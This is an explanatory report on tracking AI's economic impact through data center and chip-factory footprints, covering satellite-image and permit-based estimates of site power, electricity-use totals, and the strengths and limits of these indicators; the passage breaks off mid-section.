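# Tracking AI's transformation of the economy through the physical footprint of data centers and chip factories

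## What an indicator of AI transformation has to show

Companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models on specialized chips, which they install by the tens of thousands in data centers that need electricity and often water. Outsiders can track much of this through satellite images of the buildings, power plans in permit applications, and chip sales in company accounts. Researchers have therefore begun to gauge how fast AI is changing the economy by measuring AI's physical footprint, meaning the land, electricity, water and materials that data centers and chip factories use.

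AI transformation means large, lasting change that AI causes in production, work and research. Better models and more spending on them do not amount to transformation. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* looks for a change at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution, in a far shorter time. In July 2026 the lab saw no decisive evidence of one. The 96 AI data centers that the research group Epoch AI follows can together draw 19.6 gigawatts, well above New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. The growth in physical capacity is clear, but it is much less clear whether it foretells an economic change.

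### Chips, buildings and units

Training a model means running calculations over vast amounts of data until the model has learned the patterns in it. Training a recent leading language model takes around 10^26 calculations, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use*. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer a request, takes something like 10^14 calculations per response. An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of these calculations in parallel. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024, which draws up to 700 watts by Nvidia's specification. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do the same job.

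Operators pack the chips into racks. One current Nvidia rack is a little over two meters tall, holds 72 chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as a single AI data center if they are near each other (usually within 10 kilometers), share a hardware owner or operator, and run hardware specialized for AI.

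Megawatts (MW) measure power, the rate at which a site draws energy at a given moment or could draw it at most. Megawatt-hours (MWh) measure energy, and one MWh is one megawatt drawn for one hour. A thousand megawatts make a gigawatt (GW), and a million megawatt-hours make a terawatt-hour (TWh). Seattle uses around 9 million MWh a year, which is an average draw of about 1 GW over the year's 8,760 hours.

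A site's capacity, the most power it can draw, is measured in megawatts, while its annual consumption is measured in megawatt-hours or terawatt-hours. Converting capacity to consumption requires the utilization rate, which is the average share of installed capacity in use over time. Epoch AI estimates that average draw is typically 60–80% of capacity, so a 100 MW data center consumes roughly 530,000 to 700,000 MWh a year, compared with 876,000 MWh if it ran at full capacity all year.

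A data center's capacity can also be given as either IT power, which supplies only the computing equipment, or facility power, which adds cooling, electrical losses and lighting. When two buildings were running at the OpenAI-Oracle site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI estimated the site's IT power at 206 MW and its facility power at 288 MW. The standard measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a facility uses over some period divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Google's data centers averaged 1.09 in 2025, which means 9 MWh of overhead for every 100 MWh of computing. Peak PUE is the same ratio for capacity, which at Abilene was 288 divided by 206, or 1.4. It tends to be higher than ordinary PUE because cooling uses the most power on hot days.

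Chips account for less than half of a data center's total power. For one recent Nvidia system, Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.53 to get server power, by another 1.14 to get IT power and by 1.4 to get facility power, a combined factor of 2.44. A "1 GW data center" could thus contain about 0.4 GW of chips, and an analyst who confuses these measures of power will make a larger error than most of those people worry about.

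Because chips differ in computing capacity, analysts measure them in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 at a stated number format, usually 8-bit, in which the chip uses eight binary digits for each value. To convert, analysts divide a chip's peak operations per second by the H100's and multiply by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100e. Nvidia's data sheet lists 3,958 trillion operations per second for the H100, but that figure assumes the chip skips zeros, a shortcut that most training does not use, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* halves it.

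### From chip factory to economic effect

Statements that "AI is growing fast" tend to conflate four things: the inputs to AI, the capability of the models, how much people use them, and the resulting economic or social change. These grow at different speeds. Electricity use at AI-focused data centers rose by 50% in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), while major model providers reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a US Federal Reserve note, cites measurements in which the length of software task that models can complete has doubled every several months. The Stanford lab found that US productivity growth in mid-2026 was about the same as before.

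It helps to lay the steps out as a chain, with what outsiders can measure at each link.

| Link | What outsiders can measure | Why the next link may not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Factory size, electricity and water use, chips sold | Chips wait for a building and for power |
| Data centers | Land, buildings, cooling equipment, permits, grid requests, MW of capacity | Sites open late, fill up slowly or never open |
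| Electricity | MWh consumed, water for cooling | Older chips do less computing per MWh |
| Computing | H100e installed | Chips sit idle or run internal experiments |
| AI work done | Users, revenue, volume of text generated | Customers have to change how they work |
| Economic effect | Output, productivity, employment | |

Capital expenditure, company spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips, covers both the chip and data center links. Model capability has no row because it is not a link in the chain, but it sets how much useful work a unit of computing yields. The physical measures are all in the upper four rows because AI work leaves no physical trace beyond the electricity and computing it uses. Two companies with identical buildings may be getting very different amounts of work out of them. Much computing also never reaches a customer. Ostrovsky shows that final training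 runs took less than a quarter of research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, and that experiments and abandoned models accounted for much of the rest.

In Soto and colleagues' account, models get better and cheaper first, which prompts investment and adoption, and productivity gains come last, if at all. But the chain also loops, because companies order chips and start construction based on what they expect to happen at the bottom of the table. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, formalizes this loop. It combines an account of how computing drives AI development, an account of how AI automates work, and a growth model that also determines how much people invest.

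### Five tests

Economists have long used leading indicators, measures that move before the thing they track. The US Leading Economic Index, for example, has ten components, including permits for new housing, and runs about seven months ahead of turning points in the business cycle, according to its publisher, the business research group The Conference Board (2026). *OECD System of Composite Leading Indicators* (Gyomai and Guidetti, 2012) describes how the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, picks its own indicators. The OECD requires an economic reason for the link as well as a correlation, prefers series with broad coverage and few revisions, and checks how long and how regular the lead has been and how often the series gave false signals. Adapting these criteria to physical measures of AI gives five tests.

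1. Does the measure move with the thing it is supposed to indicate? A good one rises when AI's effects rise, stays put when they do not, and has a reason for doing so.

2. How early does it move, and how regularly? The OECD aims for an average lead of six to nine months with little variation. Data centers offer more time but less regularity. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to three years for a very large site, yet xAI finished its Colossus cluster in Memphis in 122 days, and Meta's Hyperion looked likely to take four or five years. That is only the lead over computing. The lead over any economic effect is longer by an unknown amount.

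3. How much of the world does it cover? Epoch AI's database started with 13 US sites and about 15% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By December 3, 2026 the estimate was 46%, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%. Anyone who simply plots the database's total over time will mistake some of the research group's progress for the industry's.

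4. How stable is the conversion between the measure and the thing indicated? Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana has more IT power than Colossus 2 in Memphis (1,037 MW against 946) and less computing (818,000 H100e against 1,112,000). So a megawatt buys about 790 H100e at one site and 1,175 at the other. Further down the chain things get much worse. The IEA estimates that energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, while newer uses such as video generation and agents that work through long tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query.

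5. Can interested parties distort it? A developer gains from looking big to investors and from reserving more power than it needs. The IEA notes that data centers often oversize their grid connections at first. Nobody has to lie for this to matter, since plans shrink too: the developer Crusoe cut its Goodnight site in Texas from seven planned buildings to as few as three or four.

Business cycles have turned many times, so the OECD can check whether a candidate series turned first. An AI transformation on the scale that the Stanford lab has in mind has never happened, so researchers cannot check how far in advance data center construction would signal it. They can test the links one at a time, asking whether construction predicts capacity and whether capacity predicts consumption, and draw what analogies they can from older physical proxies for growth, such as electricity use or lights at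 night. But a measure may do well on every link that can be tested and still fail to predict the transformation itself.

### The case for counting hardware

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) is about regulation, but its reasoning also applies to measurement. Large-scale AI needs thousands of chips in big buildings that use a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. Computing power comes in units that people can count and verify. A handful of firms dominate the main steps of chip production, so counting their output covers most of the world's supply. Algorithms and trained models can't be tracked this way, because a company can double the quality of its software without anyone outside noticing.

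A large site is hard to hide because it has to release its heat, and most modern AI data centers do this through rows of chillers or cooling towers that a satellite can see. Epoch AI argues that the popular comparison with the Manhattan Project is poor because this visibility makes a program of this size much harder to keep secret.

The evidence also comes early. Soto and colleagues call the US Census Bureau's series on data center construction a leading indicator of anticipated computing demand, because builders finish the structure before anyone installs computers in it. A foundation laid at the end of 2026 gives some evidence about the computing available in 2028, which no survey of AI users does.

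Physical measures are also easier to compare across companies. A megawatt is the same quantity at Google as at a small cloud company, whereas firms choose their own definitions of "active user" and publish the number when it makes them look good. The IEA observes that no comprehensive statistics exist on how often and how deeply people use AI. The realistic alternative to physical measures is therefore often a patchwork of company announcements and surveys, and the surveys mostly record whether a firm uses AI at all, not how much it uses.

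Buildings are also stronger evidence of what companies expect from AI than press releases are, because they cost far more. Epoch AI's cost model puts a data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including chips. And if AI does come to perform a large share of the world's work, it will need physical hardware to run on. The Stanford lab includes energy consumption and electricity generation among its twelve indicators because it expects that rapid, automation-driven growth would need a lot of energy even if the machines became much more efficient.

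### The case against

All of those advantages belong to the inputs. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "long causal chain" between gains in AI capability and effects on society, and argue that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. They divide the path into four stages: models, products, early adoption, and the structural, organizational or legal changes that adoption may require. Each stage limits how fast change can happen. Their example of a limit that better technology does not remove is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century equipment despite the enormous cost of keeping it, and more data centers would not have fixed that. They expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing quickly, and a physical measure would mislead most in that case.

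A construction boom may also reflect expectations more than current demand. The $38 billion is a real commitment, but the builder made it on the basis of a forecast. Gyomai and Guidetti separate indicators that lead because they sit early in the production process, such as construction approvals, from those that respond to expectations, such as share prices. Data centers look like the first kind but behave partly like the second. The IEA reports that the investment has outgrown company balance sheets and depends on capital markets, so the pace of building is sensitive to what investors think AI will earn. Construction could fall while use of AI is still climbing if investors lose confidence, or soar for years ahead of any use if they are too hopeful.

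Megawatts and gross domestic product (GDP) can also rise together before AI has done any useful work, because building data centers is itself economic activity. A simple correlation between them would therefore pass the test of moving together without showing that AI had transformed the economy. Soto and colleagues estimate that AI-related investment added meaningfully to US growth from 2025 through the first quarter of 2026, although imports of equipment offset much of it in some quarters. They interpret the evidence as showing that the United States is in a "buildout phase", with no broad effect on jobs or productivity yet.

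Physical measures of data centers and chip factories can also miss AI's effects elsewhere in the economy. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (2026) separates the energy used to run AI, which data center electricity captures, from the changes in energy use when AI alters tasks in the rest of the economy. Planners currently monitor only the data centers.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who thinks explosive growth could be close, shares the skeptics' concern. 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks* reports that Cotra, when asked which early signs matter most, named observed productivity gains, automated decision-making inside companies and rigorous tests of AI's effects in the real world. None of these requires satellite imagery, though several require companies' cooperation.

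Defenders and critics of physical measures could both accept the table and still disagree about its last two rows. In *GATE*, more computing leads to more automation, which raises growth, though adjustment costs slow the process. A sustained rise in computing should therefore show up in output. Narayanan and Kapoor place many of the bottlenecks in institutions and habits, which extra computing cannot speed up. If they are right, the delay between adding a gigawatt of capacity and seeing its economic effect could be long and could differ by industry.

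## Estimating a data center's size from satellite images and permits

Companies rarely publish how much power each of their AI data centers can draw, or when each building started running. Epoch AI estimates both using satellite images and permits. Its researchers find a site, identify the equipment around the buildings, date the construction, and estimate the IT power in megawatts from the cooling equipment. If anyone has disclosed the number of chips, they check their estimate against it.

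### Finding and recognizing a site

Researchers usually start with company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases rather than images. For example, they learned about Amazon data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times. They then searched Madison County in Google Earth until they found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and compared the buildings on it with those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Searching for one site can also lead to others. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus in an Ohio business park, the researchers found Amazon and Microsoft data centers by chance.

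From above, a large data center looks much like a warehouse, so researchers look for equipment that a warehouse doesn't need. Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, usually on the roof or around the walls. Backup generators are boxes without fans that stand in rows along the building. In the United States, a substation, which converts grid power to a voltage the site can use, looks like a gray slab covered in boxes and cables. In China and the United Arab Emirates, substations are often inside a building, where an analyst trained on American sites could miss them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a big building with only trucks and loading areas visible around it is probably a warehouse.

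Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images with ten-meter pixels, which are enough to see cleared land and new roofs. Identifying equipment requires pixels of about 50 centimeters, and counting the small fans on a chiller requires 30 centimeters or better. Recent images at these finer resolutions cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each, so even well-studied sites have few of them. Epoch AI's record of the OpenAI-Oracle site in Abilene includes five images from more than two years of construction.

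### Dating the construction and reading permits

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* shows how the researchers combine images with other evidence to decide when a building is running.

| Date | Evidence | IT power counted as operating |
|---|---|---|
| May 31, 2024 | Land clearing starts for Buildings 1 and 2 | 0 |
| June 28, 2025 | Building 1 has its chillers | 0 |
| September 26, 2025 | Cars stand neatly parked at Building 1, construction equipment at Building 2 | 103 MW |
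| December 24, 2025 | Completion date for Building 2 in a state filing, consistent with images | 206 MW |
| March 24, 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 look complete but have few cars | 206 MW |
| May 23, 2026 | Estimated start of Buildings 3 and 4 | 412 MW |
| July 28, 2026 | Buildings 5–8 have roofs, but work continues inside | 412 MW |
| September 10, 2026 | Oracle tells investors that the customer has six buildings | 618 MW |
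| November 1, 2026 | Estimated start of Buildings 7 and 8 | 824 MW |

Some of these dates are observations and others are estimates. The November date assumes that Building 8 would take seven months to go from its stage of construction to operation, as Building 3 did from a similar stage. The date for Buildings 3 and 4 allows a month after April 22, when Oracle reported only 200 MW running. That date may be too early, because Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026) reported, citing the developer Crusoe, that neither building was online in June.

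Spinning fans are better evidence than parked cars that a data center is operating. A satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, so a moving fan blade leaves colored smears in the image. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats smears on many of the fans, together with cars at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings are operating.

Images show only what builders have already done, so the researchers rely on permits to learn what developers plan to build. Diesel generators pollute the air, so developers normally need an air-quality permit to install them. The permit documents give the number of generators and the capacity of each, and multiplying the two gives the site's backup power. Developers often install enough backup to cover a data center's peak draw, so this is a reasonable first estimate of the facility's power, but some install far less, especially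 at the largest sites. Gas turbines also need a permit, and applications often include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

### From cooling equipment to megawatts

Almost all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, so a data center's cooling capacity has to roughly match its computing load. Epoch AI took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor area. Two formulas then convert a count of cooling units into power:

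IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The first formula divides by a cooling overhead because the cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. Total cooling capacity is between IT power and facility power, so the overhead must be between 1 and the peak PUE. When it has no better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

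One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska has seven cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water. Each tower has two fans 5.5 meters across. The model uses these figures to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document gives the capacity as a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which can be converted to megawatts in three steps.

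1. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", a unit of heat removal. 144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons.
2. One cooling tower ton is 15,000 British thermal units per hour, which equals 4,396 watts.
3. 48,160 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 million watts, or 211.7 MW.

The estimate from the image is within 0.6% of the figure from the permit, but this comparison only tests the estimate of cooling capacity. The convention in the first step also assumes that the water cools by 10 degrees Fahrenheit in the tower, and Google may run the tower differently.

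Estimating IT power from cooling capacity is harder. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the first formula would give this building between 175 and 210 MW of IT power, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists each building at only 79 MW and doesn't explain the gap. Google may have installed spare towers or added capacity for chips that run hotter. Either way, the cooling equipment at Omaha seems to give only an upper limit on the computing load.

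### Checking against the chips

When researchers know how many chips a building holds, they can estimate its power without looking at the cooling at all:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

Server power per chip includes the chip's share of the memory, networking and ordinary processors in its server. The IT overhead, a factor of 1.14, covers the rest of the computing equipment. Epoch AI trusts this method more than the cooling model but can use it less often, because companies seldom disclose chip counts.

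Crusoe did disclose a chip count for Abilene. Each building there has 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. A rack of 72 such chips draws 130 kW, or about 1,806 watts per chip, according to *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a report for the IEA (Spencer and Singh, 2026). Multiplying by 50,000 chips and by 1.14 gives 103 MW, the same IT power that Epoch AI lists for each building. With a peak PUE of 1.4, facility power would be 144 MW.

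Epoch AI had six estimates of the facility power of an Abilene building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some were direct reports of power capacity, and others came from the cooling and chip models. After comparing them, the researchers judged 147 MW the most trustworthy and consistent figure, which is close to what the chip count implies. The midpoint of the range is about 165 MW, so they evidently gave more weight to the lower estimates. Across all eight buildings, the lowest estimate would give a total of 1,112 MW and the highest 1,520 MW.

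Oracle's September 2026 announcement supports the lower figures. Oracle put the six finished buildings at 618 MW, which is exactly 103 MW each and matches what Crusoe reported earlier. However, Oracle may have been repeating the design specification, in which case its figure isn't a second measurement.

At most sites nobody has disclosed the chips, and the researchers have to run the calculation backwards:

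Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

They infer the type of chip from what the owner had bought by then, assuming that chips go into service one quarter after they are sold. The chip count for these sites is derived from the power estimate, so it cannot be used to check that estimate.

### How wrong the estimates can be

Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 100 MW probably has between 71 and 140 MW. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel in a total across many sites. A wrong assumption about cooling overhead would not cancel, because it would skew many estimates in the same direction.

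Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be as much as double or half the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large. It obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and the model was almost exactly right in both. Where it had some other reference value, such as a chip count, the predictions fell between 77% and 118% of that value. But the errors were larger before the researchers tuned the model, partly on these same reference values, so it is less clear how well the model would do on an unfamiliar design.

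Because the design of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was unfamiliar, the researchers mistook its cooling units for evaporative towers, and the model produced an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were air-cooled condensers. According to Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure*, Fairwater circulates water in a sealed loop and cools it with 172 fans, each twenty feet across. Those fans are slightly bigger than the ones at Omaha, but they remove much less heat because they don't use evaporation. Each Omaha fan accounts for about 15 MW of cooling. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the first building at 369 MW of IT power, which would be just over 2 MW per fan if all 172 serve that building. The researchers noticed the mistake because the estimate was implausibly high, but at a smaller site the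 same mistake could have produced a believable number.

SynMax sells data center tracking, and its *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* (2026) lists Fairwater's first facility at 114 MW, less than a third of Epoch AI's figure. The regional grid operator was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load in the area in 2026, which makes Epoch AI's estimate more plausible, though it is only a planned load.

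The cooling model doesn't work for Amazon's standard building, which has no obvious fans on the outside but can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips draw more power in less space.

Permits can become outdated because developers change their plans after filing them. Abilene's third and fourth buildings missed the March 2026 completion date in their permits, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion there. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected four buildings at Fairwater by late 2027. By May 2026, Microsoft was preparing the ground for a new layout with eleven buildings, and Epoch AI had moved the completion date to 2028. Permits can also understate what is on the site. According to the Federation of American Scientists, aerial photographs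 of xAI's Colossus site in Memphis from spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, while the company had permission for 15.

Even when the size estimate is right, the user of a site may be unknown. AI companies rent computing from cloud companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and often keep secret which buildings they use and how much of each. Epoch AI calls OpenAI's use of Fairwater "likely" and Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site "speculative". Comparing OpenAI with Google by adding up their sites therefore relies partly on guesses like these.

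### What the database leaves out

Epoch AI's database now covers 99 sites. Epoch estimates their share of the world's AI computing by comparing their capacity with a world total based on chip sales. For December 3, 2026, it estimated the share at 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%, which means the world has 1.3 to 3.3 times as much AI computing as the database covers. This range is much wider than the typical error for a single site, so the database is a better guide to individual data centers than to the world total.

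Coverage has also changed quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* counted 5.2 million H100e at tracked sites on March 31, 2026, or 26% of the 20.2 million worldwide. By September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put coverage at 44% across 86 sites. To keep changes in coverage from distorting growth estimates, an analyst could follow a fixed set of sites instead. But researchers tend to pick sites that are large or about to become large, so a fixed set would probably grow faster than the industry.

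The database leans heavily toward the United States, and 37 of the 99 sites are in five states: Texas, Ohio, Virginia, Nebraska and Iowa. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad to balance this, but many governments don't put permits online. China is probably the most important gap. Spencer and Singh report that in 2025 China registered 42 clusters with more than 10,000 AI chips each, and Epoch AI did not publish its study of one Chinese site, Huawei's Horinger data center, until November 2026.

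Small sites are missing too. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a site generally needs about 100 MW of planned IT power to be included, and the many smaller ones could add up to a significant amount. Satellite images can show data centers well below that size. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify international AI agreements, describes an image classifier that missed four data centers, all below 10 MW. But satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Epoch AI mostly avoids this problem by first learning about a site from news and company statements, which don't exist for obscure sites.

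### Two other satellite studies

IEA researchers Spencer and Singh used a simpler method. They followed 21 large AI sites in the United States, with planned capacities from 600 MW to 5 GW, and estimated installed capacity from completed floor space. By this measure, the sites' total installed capacity tripled in 18 months to more than 6 GW.

Floor space is easier to measure than fans, and it can be used to estimate capacity even where the cooling equipment is hidden. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) found that floor space correlates strongly with power capacity, and used it with other features, such as climate, to fill in missing capacities. However, power per square meter keeps rising. Spencer and Singh put a rack of Nvidia's 2020 generation at about 13 kW, a tenth of the power of a current rack. A conversion from floor space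 to power based on older buildings would therefore underestimate the capacity of new ones.

Builders also finish the floor space before anyone switches on the chips. In late July 2026, all eight Abilene buildings had roofs, so an estimate based on floor space could have put the site at its full 824 MW when Epoch AI counted 412 MW. The tripling the IEA reports is therefore better evidence of construction than of computers in operation.

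The Federation of American Scientists used images to check what companies said about particular sites. In October 2024 the developer Khazna announced a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, that would be running by the third quarter of 2025. According to an April 2025 press release, the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The steel was only nearing completion around August. By then Khazna had also moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, which fits the images much better. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

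The same study looked at Colossus in Memphis, where the local utility had said one substation would supply 150 MW. Later images showed a third substation of about the same size, so the study inferred another 150 MW, which the utility's statements broadly confirmed. Epoch AI's methods gave a range of roughly 200 to 500 MW for the site, against a published capacity of 300 MW. The study isn't fully independent of Epoch AI, because its author had helped label Epoch AI's satellite images.

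### Whether images can show how heavily a site is used

A finished data center looks much the same from above whether its chips are busy or idle. Moving fans show that the cooling is on but not how much heat it is removing. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that ordinary satellite images are better for tracking construction than operation.

Thermal images can help show whether a data center is running, since a working one gives off heat all day. SynMax flew a thermal drone over Fairwater on August 20, 2026 and found some parts of one hall's cooling equipment distinctly warm and others close to air temperature. It concluded that the hall was running at partial load or still ramping up. Microsoft had reported a second hall operational, but it showed no strong heat signal because its cooling units are on the sides of the building and hard to read from above. The midday sun had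 also warmed idle equipment and nearby concrete, which reduced the contrast. The flight therefore gave good evidence that one hall was running but didn't measure its load.

Satellites can cover more sites than drones, but in less detail. Friedland (2025) explored free thermal data from the Landsat 8 satellite at a data center in Atlanta. Landsat's thermal pixels are about 100 meters across, too coarse to separate one row of chillers from the next. The British company SatVu sells thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 meters. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that these can reveal when a site starts operating, often days or weeks before the owner announces it. That is plausible, but it also claims that the method works in any weather, which is implausible because clouds block thermal infrared. Heat also doesn't identify the type of computing. For example, the data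 center in the thermal image that SatVu (2025) released to promote the method belongs to a bitcoin mining company.

Air pollution is another clue, but only at data centers that burn their own gas rather than taking power from the grid. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used a NASA satellite that observes the United States every hour to study the power plant that supplies Colossus 2. Emissions rose as the plant ramped up and reached levels far above what its permit implied. Hourly measurements can show how the plant's operation changes over time, which a photograph of the building can't. But emissions depend on how cleanly the turbines burn as well as how hard they run.

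The most direct evidence of use is the electricity a site consumes. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that data centers stand out in utility records because their load is high and nearly constant day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. Getting those records usually requires cooperation from the utility or the data center's owner.

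## Estimating how much electricity AI uses

Utilities meter the electricity each data center uses, but few countries publish the readings. So researchers estimate national and world totals from things they can count more easily, such as servers, chips or buildings.

The most widely used totals come from the IEA, which estimates that the world's data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) divides the IEA's total into 155 TWh at AI-focused data centers and 330 TWh at all the others. AI-focused sites therefore used about 0.5% of the world's electricity, and data centers as a whole used about 1.5%. If AI-focused consumption grew by 50% in 2025, it was about 103 TWh in 2024. AI-focused sites would then account for about 52 of the 70 TWh that data centers added in 2025, and consumption at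 the others would have risen by 6%.

All of these numbers come from a model, and other methods give different ones.

### Counting servers

The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, starts from shipments of servers and other equipment. In outline, the calculation is:

Electricity = servers in service × average power per server × 8,760 hours × PUE

The calculation includes similar terms for storage and network equipment. The shipment data are fairly good, but the researchers have to assume how many years a server stays in service, how heavily it is used and how much overhead the building adds. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* considers this the best technical baseline for the United States, though sensitive to the assumptions about AI chips. The IEA extended the same method to the rest of the world.

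The laboratory estimated that US data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of national consumption. For 2024, the IEA estimated 183 TWh, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) estimated 177 to 192 TWh. Mytton notes that estimates used to vary far more. The agreement between the laboratory and the IEA is weak evidence that their estimates are accurate, because they share a method. EPRI's estimate is a better check, since it starts from lists of existing and announced construction projects.

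Our World in Data's latest figures show all data centers using 5% of US electricity, with AI-focused ones probably using around 2%. If national consumption is still close to the 4,000 TWh or so implied by the laboratory's figures, those shares are roughly 200 TWh and 80 TWh. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, estimates that servers used about 7% of the commercial sector's electricity in 2025. That percentage isn't directly comparable because it excludes cooling and is a share of the electricity used by businesses such as shops and offices, not by the whole country.

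World estimates are further apart. S&P Global estimates that data centers used 788 TWh in 2025, about 60% more than the IEA's estimate. Our World in Data attributes almost two-thirds of the difference to cryptocurrency mining, which probably uses 150 to 200 TWh and which only S&P Global includes. Without mining, S&P Global's estimate would still be 20–30% above the IEA's. S&P Global starts from installed capacity, so its result depends heavily on how much of that capacity it assumes is in use. The market research firm Gartner estimates 447 TWh, 8% below the IEA, according to *TokWatt* (2026), a database of the energy used in AI inference. Gartner expects 565 TWh in 2026, with AI servers using 31% of it, or about 175 TWh.

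The growth rates differ much less than the levels. S&P Global's series grew by 13.9% a year from 2020 to 2025 and the IEA's by 12.4%. An organization that makes the same mistakes every year can still get the trend about right, so following one series is a safer way to track change than comparing figures from two.

China is probably the largest source of error in the world total. In an analysis reprinted by REGlobal, the IEA estimates that Chinese data centers use about 100 TWh a year, a quarter of the world total, but warns of "substantial data gaps". If the true figure were 30% higher, the world total would rise by 30 TWh, nearly half of the growth in data centers' electricity use worldwide in 2025.

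### Counting chips

Epoch AI counts only AI chips. It estimates that running all the chips that major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW, close to New York State's peak demand of 31 GW. The formula is:

Facility power = number of chips sold × rated power per chip × 2.5

A chip's rated power is roughly the most it can draw for a sustained period, and the multiplier of 2.5 converts chip power to facility power.

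Most manufacturers do not publish how many chips they sell, so this number is also an estimate. For Nvidia, Epoch AI divides the revenue from each generation of chips by an estimated average price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that sales outside China through October 2025 came to 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. At 700 watts per Hopper chip and 1,000 per Blackwell chip, the two errors partly cancel, and the model's total power is about 4% too low.

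The estimates for other companies are less certain, especially for Amazon's Trainium. Epoch AI says most of its 90% ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate. The total for all chips should be somewhat more accurate if the errors are not all in the same direction.

For individual sites, Epoch AI uses a multiplier of 1.74 times the peak PUE, which comes to 2.1 for the biggest cloud companies and 2.4 for everyone else. The 30 GW estimate implies 12 GW of chips, so these multipliers would give 25 to 29 GW. The 96 sites that Epoch AI covered had 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power, an average PUE of 1.3. Multiplying 12 GW by 1.74 and 1.3 gives 27 GW, 10% below the published 30 GW.

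However, the 1.74 multiplier is based on one recent Nvidia system, in which the server uses 53% more power than its chips. Nvidia's DGX servers, an alternative design that includes H100 models, use at least 79% more power than their chips. If every chip were in a server like that, the total would be about 32 GW. The multiplier therefore seems accurate to within about 10%, and the number of chips is a bigger source of error.

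### Counting packaging

de Vries-Gao (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, goes one step further up the supply chain. Most leading AI chips need a process called CoWoS, in which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC joins processors and memory in a single package. TSMC could not keep up with demand for this process in 2023 and 2024, so its capacity limited how many AI chips anyone could make. The calculation for the chips made in those two years goes as follows.

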